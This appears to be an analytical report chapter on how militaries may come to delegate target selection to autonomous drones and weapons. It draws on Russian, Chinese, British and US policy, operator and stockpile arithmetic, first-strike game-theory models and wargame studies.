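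Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese companies and military researchers were adapting models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, for military use. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based planning system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Much of the other evidence came from patents, research papers and procurement notices, which show what Chinese organisations are interested in but not what they have given to combat units.

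### Russian policy and Russian drones

Russia's published military doctrine, from 2014, lists uncrewed aircraft and controlled robotic weapons among the features of modern war. This is a prediction, like the one in the Chinese white paper. Russia was more specific at the UN in 2023, when it presented a defence ministry concept for developing and using AI-enabled weapons.

In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, Russia agreed that human control over autonomous weapons was important, but said that each state should choose the form of control and that direct control need not be the only option. It also called for a human operator or an "upper-level control system" to be able to change how the weapon works or shut it down. This wording apparently allows another machine to do the job. A commander who sets limits before launch might also satisfy the policy, so it permits much of what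 supporters of bounded delegation would want, but it doesn't require the narrow limits and thorough testing they call for.

Russia's definition leaves out even more. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a fully autonomous unmanned device "other than ordnance". A drone that explodes on impact might count as ordnance, especially since Russian manufacturers call some of these drones loitering munitions. Russia could then argue that its most common attack drones aren't autonomous weapons, however they find their targets. In September 2026 Russia and the United States also got a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI removed from a UN draft, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* ("The US and Russia weakened rules on the control of autonomous weapons"), which cites The Washington Post.

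Evidence from Ukraine shows more about what Russian drones can do than about how much autonomy Russian units allow them. Since 2023, footage from Lancet attack drones has shown a frame around the target during the final approach. Tracking software draws such a frame whether a pilot or the software chose the target. The footage is therefore evidence of terminal guidance, but it doesn't prove that the software chose the target.

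The V2U, a drone that Ukraine says selects targets by itself, is a stronger case. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence listed among its components a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia module, which is powerful enough to recognise objects on board. Parts recovered from a wreck can confirm that the hardware is suitable for selecting targets, but not how the drone uses it.

The strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 is the best-documented attack. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) calls the drone fully autonomous and describes the strike as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. That overstates the drone's autonomy if, as The New York Times found, operators sent it to the petrol station. The attack is still good evidence that a Russian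 drone made at least the last choice by itself.

Bendett and Kirichenko were right to doubt Russian claims of autonomy. Russia has published no order permitting or forbidding its units to let software select targets.

### The reported British review

Britain shows how an ally of the United States might change its position. The Ministry of Defence still says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026), but it could change that intention without a vote in Parliament. It also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a standard about as flexible as the American "appropriate".

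The British promise not to build autonomous weapons has also depended on how they are defined. The ministry's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. Almost no existing weapon met that description, so the promise restricted Britain very little. In 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised the government for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon.

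In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) summarises the report and adds that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. Alistair Carns, then a defence minister, said that people should be involved but that there must always be an option to remove them. His statement is evidence that the review is real, though these accounts all go back to the Financial Times. It is less clear which rule the officials would drop, since the published policy requires human involvement but doesn't state that a person must choose every target.

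Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, and his government has published no change to the policy. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, said in a parliamentary answer that autonomous weapons could help forces operate in contested areas, but that humans must remain involved when the weapons select and engage targets. The policy's existing wording could allow much of what the officials were reportedly considering, because choosing the area and the class of target is also a form of involvement.

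### Each side cites the other

Governments regularly use their beliefs about rivals to justify their plans. American doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI as a reason complete autonomy may become necessary. In his memorandum, Trump accused competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" but gave no example. A person the Financial Times interviewed in London said "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

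The Russian state outlet Vesti soon reported, in *СМИ рассказали, в какой стране могут разрешить ИИ выбирать цели на войне* ("Media report which country may let AI choose targets in war"), that Britain was considering letting AI decide on strikes. It included Carns's remark that the enemy wouldn't care about a human in the loop. British officials had cited their adversaries, and a Russian official who wanted fewer limits on Russian drones could now cite Britain, even if neither side had seen the other field such a weapon.

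In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including in carrying out lethal strikes. Manufacturers do make such claims, and these provide some evidence of what Chinese weapons can do. But they describe what companies hope to sell abroad, and the PLA may use a different version or require an operator to approve each attack.

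A drone that needs a person's approval to attack can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be one line in a settings file, which a technician can change the night before an attack. A satellite can photograph the launchers and a spy might obtain the manual, but the setting could change afterwards. Even a captured drone shows only how its owners configured that particular drone, and only if its memory survived the crash.

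When intelligence analysts can't see whether enemy drones are set to require human approval, military planners will usually assume that the drones can choose targets themselves. If that assumption is wrong, they will have spent money on defences they didn't need, and perhaps persuaded their own government to loosen its rules. But if they wrongly assume that 1,000 drones need approval, jamming the drones' links won't stop the attacks, and they could lose a battle in a day.

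Public statements are less useful than they should be for judging how much control people keep over a weapon. A Chinese analyst who read only Anduril's marketing for the Altius would conclude that the drone can attack without an operator's approval. If the analyst also found the chief executive's statement that the operator decides, he would have to judge whether to believe it and whether it would still be true on the first day of a war.

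## How training, stockpiles and force structure could commit a military in advance

Training thousands of drone operators takes much longer than changing a drone's settings, which a technician can do overnight. A military could keep a rule that people approve each attack and still enter a war without enough people or radios to follow it. This would also count as early autonomy, even without an order.

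### How a permission becomes a dependence

Suppose an army's doctrine permits drones to select their own targets when jamming cuts their links. Commanders may never use this permission. But the officers who plan the next exercise want to try it, so they let a company's drones find and attack targets without operators for an hour. The drones do well, partly because the firing range has no civilian traffic for them to hit by mistake.

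Staff officers then ask why the company needs 60 pilots if six supervisors can run the same attack. The army moves most of the pilots to other jobs. The soldiers who stay learn to draw search areas and monitor software. They get less practice at flying through jamming or telling a launcher from a lorry in a poor image.

A company with six supervisors has little use for 60 control stations, so the army stops replacing them. It also buys fewer relays and fibre-optic spools and spends the savings on more drones.

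When war comes, the company's commander wants a person to approve every target because refugees are on the roads. Doctrine still allows her to require this, but she has six people to do it, most of them out of practice, and almost no equipment for keeping in touch with drones under jamming. She can use the drones the way the company has trained or leave most of them in their boxes, and she will probably use them if the enemy is advancing.

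Each of these decisions is reasonable, and the army could have reversed any of them. The exercise planners could have put civilian traffic on the range and counted targeting errors, and the army could have set a minimum number of pilots for each company. The process can also start when an army buys drones in bulk before writing doctrine for them.

The longer an army would need to return to human control, the more dependent it has become on autonomous targeting. A commander can withdraw permission to use it in minutes, but retraining pilots takes weeks or months, and buying and distributing new radios may take years.

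### How many people 10,000 drones need

The number of operators depends on how many drones fly at once:

operators needed = (drones in the air ÷ drones per operator) × shifts per day

In a hypothetical example, an army that keeps 10,000 drones in the air around the clock, with operators working three shifts a day, would need 30,000 operators if it assigned one to each drone, or 1,500 if it assigned one to every 20.

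If an operator costs $100,000 a year, the larger force of 30,000 operators costs $3 billion a year and the smaller force of 1,500 costs $150 million. All 10,000 drones, at $5,000 each, cost only $50 million, so anyone looking for savings will start with the operators.

Whether one operator can still approve each target for 20 drones depends on when the targets appear. If each drone finds a possible target once an hour, the operator gets one every three minutes. Spending 30 seconds on each would take ten minutes an hour, so the operator would have plenty of time to check them all.

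If one operator supervises 20 drones and they all find targets in an enemy column in the same minute, judging each target for 30 seconds would take ten minutes. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than 16 km in that time. The operator could instead spend three seconds on each target, approve the column as a group or let the drones select targets. The first option would make individual approval a formality, and the other two would eliminate it. Even when there are few targets, software would select which of the 20 video feeds the operator sees.

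Returning to one operator per drone would be hard. With 500 operators on duty at any time, the smaller force could fly only 5 per cent of the fleet that way. If the army's schools could train 2,000 operators every eight weeks, they would need more than two years to produce the missing 28,500.

However, the figure of 30,000 applies only if every drone flies all day, and small attack drones don't. If each drone makes one half-hour flight and its operator needs another half hour to prepare, 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts could fly all 10,000 drones individually in a day.

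An army can own a huge stock of drones and still afford to have a person control each one if it launches them one after another. Individual control becomes very expensive when the war plan calls for thousands of drones in the air at once, as a plan to overwhelm a major power's air defences might.

### Scarce interceptors and cheap drones

The war with Iran has used up many of the missiles that American forces would need to defend against China. In September 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, estimated that the United States had used between half and two-thirds of its combined stock of four kinds of interceptor since June 2025. Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) lists them as the Patriot, the THAAD, the SM-3 and the SM-6. The CBO thinks rebuilding the stock could take at least five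 years, even if factories speed up production.

The estimate is uncertain because the Pentagon doesn't publish its inventory and didn't answer the CBO's questions. The analysts compared reports of missiles fired with the number the Pentagon had bought. Other counts roughly agree with theirs. The National's *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal* (2026) cites a CSIS analysis in which the stock of Patriots fell from 2,330 at the start of the war to fewer than 850 by the end of July, a loss of at least 63 per cent. The THAAD stock fell from 452 to about 250, a loss of about 45 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* cites a press report of about 1,700 Patriots and 200 THAADs fired. These counts all rely on public reporting, so they may share errors.

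The Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls". The Army also appears concerned, as it asked for money to buy 2,798 Patriots in fiscal year 2027, compared with 233 the year before. President Trump, however, says the country has "virtually unlimited amounts" of mid- to high-grade ammunition, and Admiral Cooper says he is "not concerned at all", according to CBS News' *Iran War could cost $2 billion per month, Congressional Budget Office estimates*.

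Cheap drones can only partly make up for a shortage of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. Interceptor drones like Ukraine's Octopus can stop slow attack drones and save Patriots for faster targets, but firing many cheap interceptors instead of a few expensive ones means more engagements to approve. Against ballistic missiles, CSIS sees "no good alternatives" to Patriot and THAAD. A force short of both might put more effort into destroying missile launchers before they fire, which may require drones to search in jammed areas.

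Scarcity is also a reason to keep a person in the loop. The CBO estimates that an advanced SM-3 costs about $28 million. A crew with ten left and no replacements for years needs to avoid wasting one on a false target. The shortage is therefore a clearer reason to buy cheap weapons than to let them fire without approval.

Weapons for attack could run short too. A commission set up by Congress warned in 2024 that the United States could largely exhaust its munitions within three to four weeks of a war with China, and some anti-ship missiles within days, according to The Pulse of NH's *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation*. Ships have to return to port when they run out of missiles because crews can't reload at sea, according to CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update*. By the fourth week, a commander who had thought of drones as a supplement might have few other weapons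 left. If the military had never hired operators for those drones, she would have to let the drones choose their own targets or stop attacking.

### Storage near the front and peacetime updates

To use short-range drones in the Taiwan Strait, the United States would have to store them on Taiwan or on nearby Japanese or Philippine islands before a crisis. Once fighting began, China could attack the ships and aircraft bringing reinforcements, so the soldiers who guarded the drones in peacetime might have to launch them.

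Suppose ten soldiers look after 400 drones. If each flight takes an hour including preparation, they could control every drone individually and use up the stock in 40 hours. But if they expected enemy missiles to destroy the store within an hour, they would want to launch all 400 at once, which is more than ten people can control individually. Sending more operators in advance would solve this, if the host government agreed. Operators elsewhere could help by satellite, as long as the link survived.

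Drones that recognise targets also need current pictures of the enemy's ships and vehicles, from many angles and in bad weather. Intelligence staff can collect these more easily in peacetime. Technicians must then load the new software onto the drones in storage. At 15 minutes per drone, updating 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, so about five full-time technicians could do it every three months.

Testing the updates would take more effort. If the updates changed the algorithms enough to require a new senior review under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon would have to review them very quickly, keep older software on its drones or rely on waivers.

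Collecting target data doesn't by itself commit a military to autonomous targeting, because the same images can help terminal guidance stay locked on to a tank that a pilot has chosen. But attacks under human control also require radios that are reprogrammed frequently to get through jamming, and pilots who have practiced. If a military kept its target data current but neglected radio updates and pilot training, its drones would be ready only for attacks without human approval.

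### Replicator and the new American commands

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to help the United States keep pace with China. The systems were to be "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that officials insisted humans would always be in control. Outside experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially if the military used swarms.

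Replicator missed its target of thousands of drones. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the Pentagon had received only hundreds. Some were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity, and the Pentagon struggled to find software that could coordinate drones from different manufacturers. The Pentagon handed the work to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Because so few drones arrived on time, Replicator was not a test of whether large numbers of drones would push people into supervising them.

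The Autonomous Warfare Command that Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 is a larger commitment. He also set up Project Agincourt, a team led by Owen West and Max Strasiser that has a year to prepare the command. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military department will also introduce new job categories so that troops can make a career in autonomy. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up its own component of the command.

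On 30 November West and Strasiser set these deadlines in a memo obtained by Vincent:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress about the command's powers over purchasing and personnel |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate the first permanent commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

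Accounts differ on what the Pentagon needs from Congress to create a new combatant command. Vincent reports that such a command must be authorised by law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress, though the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander and special budget powers might need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command, but the House version would not. West and Strasiser wrote that without new legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

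On 1 October, a day after Hegseth's speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the Army to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and an acquisition office for autonomy, Defense Daily reports. He also told it to create autonomous units in branches including aviation, armour and artillery, and to speed up the fielding of six kinds of system by fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027.

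These announcements often blur the difference between uncrewed and autonomous weapons. An uncrewed weapon has nobody on board, but an operator may still choose every target. The Army's list mixes systems that might select targets with others that have no reason to:

| On the Army's list | What it might do without a person | Would software select targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous fires | Drive a launcher into position and aim it | Only if it also decides what to fire at |
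| Combat vehicles | Drive and keep formation | Only if the gun can fire without approval |
| Watercraft resupply | Carry cargo | No |
| Breaching systems | Clear mines and obstacles | Not normally |
| Reconnaissance and target acquisition | Find and report targets | It may propose them for a person to approve |
| Manned-unmanned teaming | Accompany a crewed aircraft or vehicle | Depends on what the crew delegates |

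The orders commit the United States to more uncrewed forces. They give officers careers and budgets that depend on such weapons, and those officers will resist cuts. The new career fields could support human approval by producing the thousands of trained operators needed to approve attacks individually, or weaken it by producing a small number of supervisors for large swarms. The outcome depends largely on the number of operators per drone in the new units, but published accounts of the orders don't include that number.

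### The railway timetables of 1914

People who worry that military plans can take decisions away from governments often cite the First World War. Stephen Van Evera, in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), argued that European leaders greatly exaggerated the advantages of attacking, so their armies adopted plans that depended on speed. Germany's plan called for attacking France through Belgium before Russia was ready, so German mobilisation led almost directly to invasion. Jack Snyder, in *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive, 1914 and 1984* (1984), put more blame on general staffs, which preferred offensive plans partly for institutional reasons and left diplomats little time.

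Marc Trachtenberg's *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990) disagrees, arguing that political leaders understood that general mobilisation would probably mean war and made their choices knowingly. Tsar Nicholas II had not lost control to his generals, because he could still cancel the order. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day, when his foreign minister argued that war had become unavoidable.

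Trachtenberg's reply is convincing on whether leaders chose war, but it doesn't show that they had many ways to fight one. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly believed that Britain might keep France neutral, and he told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a large eastern deployment, so the Kaiser could delay the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours but had no current plan to use instead.

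Even this constraint may have been weaker than Moltke believed. Hermann von Staabs, who had headed the general staff's railway section, later wrote a book arguing that the trains could have carried the army east. Moltke may have given up this option because he had never prepared to use it.

Autonomous weapons could constrain a commander in a similar way. If she had 500 operators on duty and 10,000 drones, she would still have the authority to require individual approval of targets, but she would have to ground most of the fleet. However, letting a drone choose a target is a much smaller decision than going to war, and a government can keep a reserve of pilots more easily than a second railway plan for moving a million men. Military inspectors could also test for the problem in peacetime by ordering a unit, halfway through an exercise, to approve every target individually and measuring how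 many attacks it had to give up.

### What slows commitment

Militaries sometimes buy an autonomous weapon and then don't rely on it. In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk that could fly more than 400 km and search for a ship with its own radar. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the Navy never fired one in combat and withdrew it in the early 1990s. The missile took about half an hour to fly that far, and commanders were reluctant to fire it when they couldn't be sure which ship it would find. The Navy also had aircraft and shorter-range missiles for attacking ships, so it could still fight without this one.

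Commanders have distrusted even armed robots that a person fires. In 2007 the US Army sent three SWORDS robots to Iraq. These were small tracked vehicles with machine guns that soldiers fired by remote control. Units kept them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and the robots never fired in combat. The war in Ukraine has since made officers much more familiar with armed drones, so this distrust may be weaker now.

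The Government Accountability Office (GAO) wants testing to help the Pentagon field weapons faster, although testing takes time and a bad result can stop a weapon from being fielded. The GAO recommended bringing in testers earlier and repeating tests as a design changes, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations. The Navy rejected one that would have required its test plans to include continuing input from the people who use the weapons, saying its existing policy already covered this. Such input could let crews who distrust a weapon object before the Navy buys it in bulk.

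Budgets can also slow commitment. The CBO estimates that replacing the munitions used against Iran up to 1 August will cost $21.7 billion, and new drones have to compete with that for funding. But a tight budget may also lead a military to spend less on operators, who could cost far more than the drones they fly.

The GAO's October 2026 report, *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the Pentagon's internal oversight of AI is weak. The department had 378 AI projects, or "use cases", in February, many of them unrelated to weapons. Its responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts, which left one person for every 126 projects. If fully staffed, the division would still have only one person for every 38.

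By April the Pentagon had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to solve shared problems didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. Officials in four parts of the department told the Government Accountability Office that more collaboration could have helped with difficulties they had during the gap.

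The Pentagon agreed to write a charter and address the staffing problem, but it had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised. In January, Hegseth had said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

The understaffed division also helps to teach the forces about AI. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that troops need to recognise when handing a decision to a machine may be inappropriate, and that the shortage of staff could make it harder to teach them this. The GAO did not look into whether the Pentagon was becoming dependent on autonomous targeting.

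## Whether fear of a first strike pushes delegation before a war

Budgets and training plans can make a military depend on autonomous targeting without anyone intending it. A government may also deliberately delegate targeting to autonomous systems before a war because it fears that an enemy's first attack will destroy its forces or cut them off from their commanders.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

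The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how each side's fear of a first strike can increase the other's. In one of his examples, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall into this trap merely by reasoning about each other. He examined the idea of a "multiplier", in which a small initial chance of attack grows as each side fears what the other fears. A simplified version, which is not Schelling's own model, is:

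chance of attack = basic chance ÷ (1 − fear factor)

The basic chance is how likely a side is to attack for reasons of its own. The fear factor is how many percentage points its chance of attacking rises for each percentage point of risk that the other side will attack. If the basic chance is 1 per cent and the fear factor is 0.5, each side's chance of attacking rises to 2 per cent. If the fear factor is 0.8, it rises to 5 per cent. Neither side has become more aggressive, but each has more to lose by waiting. When both sides' forces can survive a first attack, the fear factor is close to zero and the chance stays near 1 per cent, which is what crisis stability means in practice.

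### The first hour over Taiwan

Both sides in a war over Taiwan would have a lot to lose by waiting. The United States keeps many of its aircraft in the region at a few large bases, such as Kadena in Okinawa, Japan, which is roughly 600 km from Taiwan and well within range of Chinese missiles. In a wargame of a Chinese invasion that CSIS ran 24 times for a 2023 study, the United States lost far more aircraft on the ground than in the air. China would have to gather its invasion fleet in ports that American missiles can reach. Both sides depend on satellites, and Chinese military writers want to attack data links and headquarters early.

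The two sides' nuclear forces make the fear of a first strike worse. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) points out that some Chinese missile bases control both nuclear and conventional brigades, so these brigades may share command systems. An American attack meant to disable the command systems of China's conventional missiles could therefore look like the start of a nuclear strike.

A government that fears a first strike could strike first itself, or it could delegate. If it expects only minutes of warning, it can set its defences to fire automatically. If it expects to lose its headquarters, it can authorise its units or weapons to carry on without orders. Delegation might even reduce the temptation to strike first, because a government is under less pressure to act early if it trusts its forces to respond without it.

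Rivals also watch each other's choices about delegation. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines but might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". In that case, he said, the United States would have to decide how best to compete.

### Defence, retaliation and attack

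Fear of a first strike is a better reason to delegate the defense of one's own forces than to delegate other tasks. Missiles may arrive before anyone can approve each shot, so a ship's captain may switch the ship's defenses to automatic mode as tension rises. These weapons endanger only what comes near the ship, but they could still shoot down an airliner or a Chinese patrol aircraft by mistake.

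Retaliation means attacking the enemy's launchers, ships or bases after the enemy has attacked. The officers who would order it may be dead or out of contact by then, which is a reason to delegate the authority beforehand. But whoever holds that authority has to know that an attack has happened and who carried it out. Losing contact with headquarters doesn't establish either, because a failed router could cause it as well as a missile strike.

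If 40 ships each lose contact for ten minutes once during a month-long crisis, a rule that transfers authority after ten minutes of silence would do so 40 times without an attack. If the rule also required a second sign of attack, and that sign appeared by mistake in one such outage in a hundred, it would cause 0.4 mistaken transfers on average. But an enemy who began with jamming alone might never produce the second sign. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described the same difficulty in warning systems, which may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or a plane for a seagull. He wrote that, for a given budget, guarding more strictly against one error generally means guarding less strictly against the other.

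Fear of losing command is a poor reason for delegating a first attack. A government that strikes first chooses the moment, its headquarters and communication links still work, and people can approve the fixed targets weeks in advance. It may want drones to hunt for mobile launchers behind enemy jamming, but that is because launchers are hard to hit.

In practice, it can be hard to separate defense from retaliation, and retaliation from a first strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) points out that some automatic systems already fire at the source of incoming fire. A defensive weapon may therefore retaliate within seconds. If the United States stored drones in Japan to hunt Chinese launchers after an attack, the drones could also hunt them before one. Chinese planners could see the drones but not the orders to use them only after an attack.

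### A dilemma in numbers

A simple model shows how two cautious governments could both delegate and both regret it. All the numbers are invented. In the model, an unwanted war does 100 units of harm to each side.

Each side thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the other will launch a surprise attack during the crisis. Delegating defence and retaliation would save 30 units if the attack came. But a side that delegates also creates a 0.5 per cent chance that its weapons will start a war by accident, at a cost of 100 units to each side. Its expected gain is:

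(2% × 30) − (0.5% × 100) = 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1

An accidental war costs a country as much when the rival's weapons start it. If the rival delegates too, each side loses another 0.5 and ends at −0.4. The results for one side are:

| | The rival does not delegate | The rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| It does not delegate | 0 | −0.5 |
| It delegates | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side improves its own result by 0.1 by delegating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both delegate than if neither does.

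The dilemma exists only if the expected saving is between 0.5 and 1.0. Neither side would delegate below that range, and both would be better off delegating above it, because the saving would exceed the two accident risks combined. With 30 units at stake, the range corresponds to a chance of surprise attack between about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent. No intelligence service can estimate that chance so precisely, so two competent staffs could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

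### When the dilemma disappears

Dispersing forces is one way to reduce the pressure to delegate. Moving sixty aircraft from a single base to ten airfields replaces one large target with ten small ones. If delegation would then save 10 units instead of 30, the expected saving falls to 0.2 units. Delegating would now leave a side 0.3 units worse off on balance, so neither side does it. Dispersal should also make a surprise attack less likely, because the attack would achieve less.

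The dilemma can also disappear if delegation deters the attack. Suppose a surprise attack would inflict a loss of 100 units on the victim without delegation and 70 with it. If the chance of attack without delegation is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 2.0. If delegation lowers that chance to 1 per cent, because the attacker sees that automatic defences would blunt the attack, the expected loss is 0.7. The reduction of 1.3 is larger than the two accident risks combined, so both sides are better off even if both delegate.

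But delegation could instead frighten the rival into attacking. If the chance of attack rises from 2 to 3 per cent, the expected loss with delegation is 3% × 70 = 2.1, which is more than the original 2.0 even without counting accidents. Automatic defences around a ship probably belong with the first case, and weapons with standing authority to destroy the rival's launchers with the second, because the rival might lose those launchers if it waited.

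A government may also misjudge how safe its weapons are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes an early "hype" period, when people think a technology works better than it does, and a "trust gap" that may open later, when it works better than people think. In the model, officials who put the accident risk at 0.3 per cent would expect to break even if both sides delegated. If the true risk were 0.5 per cent, they would not see the dilemma and would end at −0.4.

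### How accidents could escalate

The model adds the two sides' accident risks together, but the risks may increase when autonomous forces meet. Altmann and Sauer imagine swarms of drones close to each other during a severe crisis. The software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, perhaps by counter-attacking before it loses its own drones. A sudden manoeuvre, a malfunction or a glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start the shooting. Neither side could test the encounter in advance. If this interaction added another 0.5 per cent chance of war, both sides in the model would end at −0.9.

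Altmann and Sauer give civilian examples of software interacting in ways its owners did not intend. In 2011, two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which automatic trading halts stopped. Paul Scharre warns in *Army of None* of a similar "flash war". No authority could halt both armies in such a war the way an exchange can halt trading.

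The analogy with automated trading explains how shooting might start better than it explains how the shooting would become a war. A trading program can place thousands of orders at almost no cost, but a swarm runs out of drones. Once the drones are gone, two governments have to decide what to do next, and governments often hold back. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response, then cancelled them, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

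The model's 0.5 per cent is therefore the product of two chances, such as a 10 per cent chance of an accidental engagement and a 5 per cent chance that the engagement leads to war. Delegated defence mainly affects the first chance. Delegated retaliation also raises the second, because the machines could respond to an accident with a larger attack before any government could decide to hold back.

A slow drone launched from a distance may take minutes to arrive, which gives people time to recognise a false alarm and intervene. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that experts in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refused to. In the model, one side could lower its accident risk this way without waiting for its rival.

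Altmann and Sauer also expect swarms to encourage deliberate surprise attacks, because the attacker risks no crews, the drones can be cheap, and defenders may struggle to stop many drones arriving from several directions. They accept that none of these is radically new by itself, but argue that the combination rewards whoever attacks first. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian airfields, partly supports this view, although the two countries had already been fighting for years. Altmann and Sauer both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favoured a ban.

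Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, puts more weight on what governments fear. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk on his 2019 argument, which focuses on the possibility that autonomous weapons will act faster and reduce human control over battlefield choices. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he warns that machine speed can help a country win faster but can also make it lose faster. A government that expects to lose within hours may delegate authority before a war because it doubts it will have time to decide during one.

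Horowitz's 2026 article also argues that faster software could reduce the pressure to delegate, because recognising a missile launch sooner gives commanders longer to think. An extra minute of warning could let a crew keep approving shots individually. The effect of faster machines on delegation therefore depends partly on whether a military buys them mainly to detect attacks or to carry them out.

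### What players do in wargames

No two armed forces that both have large numbers of autonomous weapons have yet faced each other in a crisis, so researchers use wargames, in which people play the decision-makers. The best-known wargame on this question is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players faced a conventional conflict involving crewed and autonomous systems, and could choose how autonomously their systems operated.

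The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed their systems' settings to signal resolve and commitment. This suggests that a government may delegate early to look as if it cannot back down, a motive that has little to do with surviving an attack. But the rival can't see a software setting, so the signal works only if the government announces the change and the rival believes it. Wong and colleagues also thought that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

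These findings come from one exploratory game. It shows that speed could lead to unintended escalation, but not how often it would. There was no matching game with slower systems, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from speed rather than from the players or the scenario. The results also depend on how the game's designers thought autonomous systems would behave.

CSIS ran a later experiment in early 2023 as a randomised trial. It used crisis games and varied how far a rival great power had integrated AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. They generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. That counts against the idea that a rival's AI will by itself frighten leaders into rash decisions. However, the trial tested strategy in a crisis, not how a commander who expects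 an attack sets a ship's weapons.

Erik Lin-Greenberg ran nearly identical games in which one group learned that an enemy had shot down a crewed aircraft and another that it had shot down a drone. He wrote in War on the Rocks that players escalated less after losing the drone, which fits Trump's decision in 2019. But the drones were remotely piloted, and the players were responding to the loss of one. An autonomous drone that killed a rival's sailors might provoke a very different response. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, contrasts his findings with a report from the Center for Naval Analyses, which argued that automated systems are likely to cause escalation but had few real cases to support this.

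The closest evidence on fear and delegation comes from a nuclear wargame with 580 players, reported in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). The game tested how players behaved when their own nuclear command systems were vulnerable to cyberattack, and when they could attack a rival's. Vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, but it encouraged them to delegate authority in advance or automate. The greater danger came from players who were overconfident that they could disable the other side's command systems and attacked its forces more aggressively.

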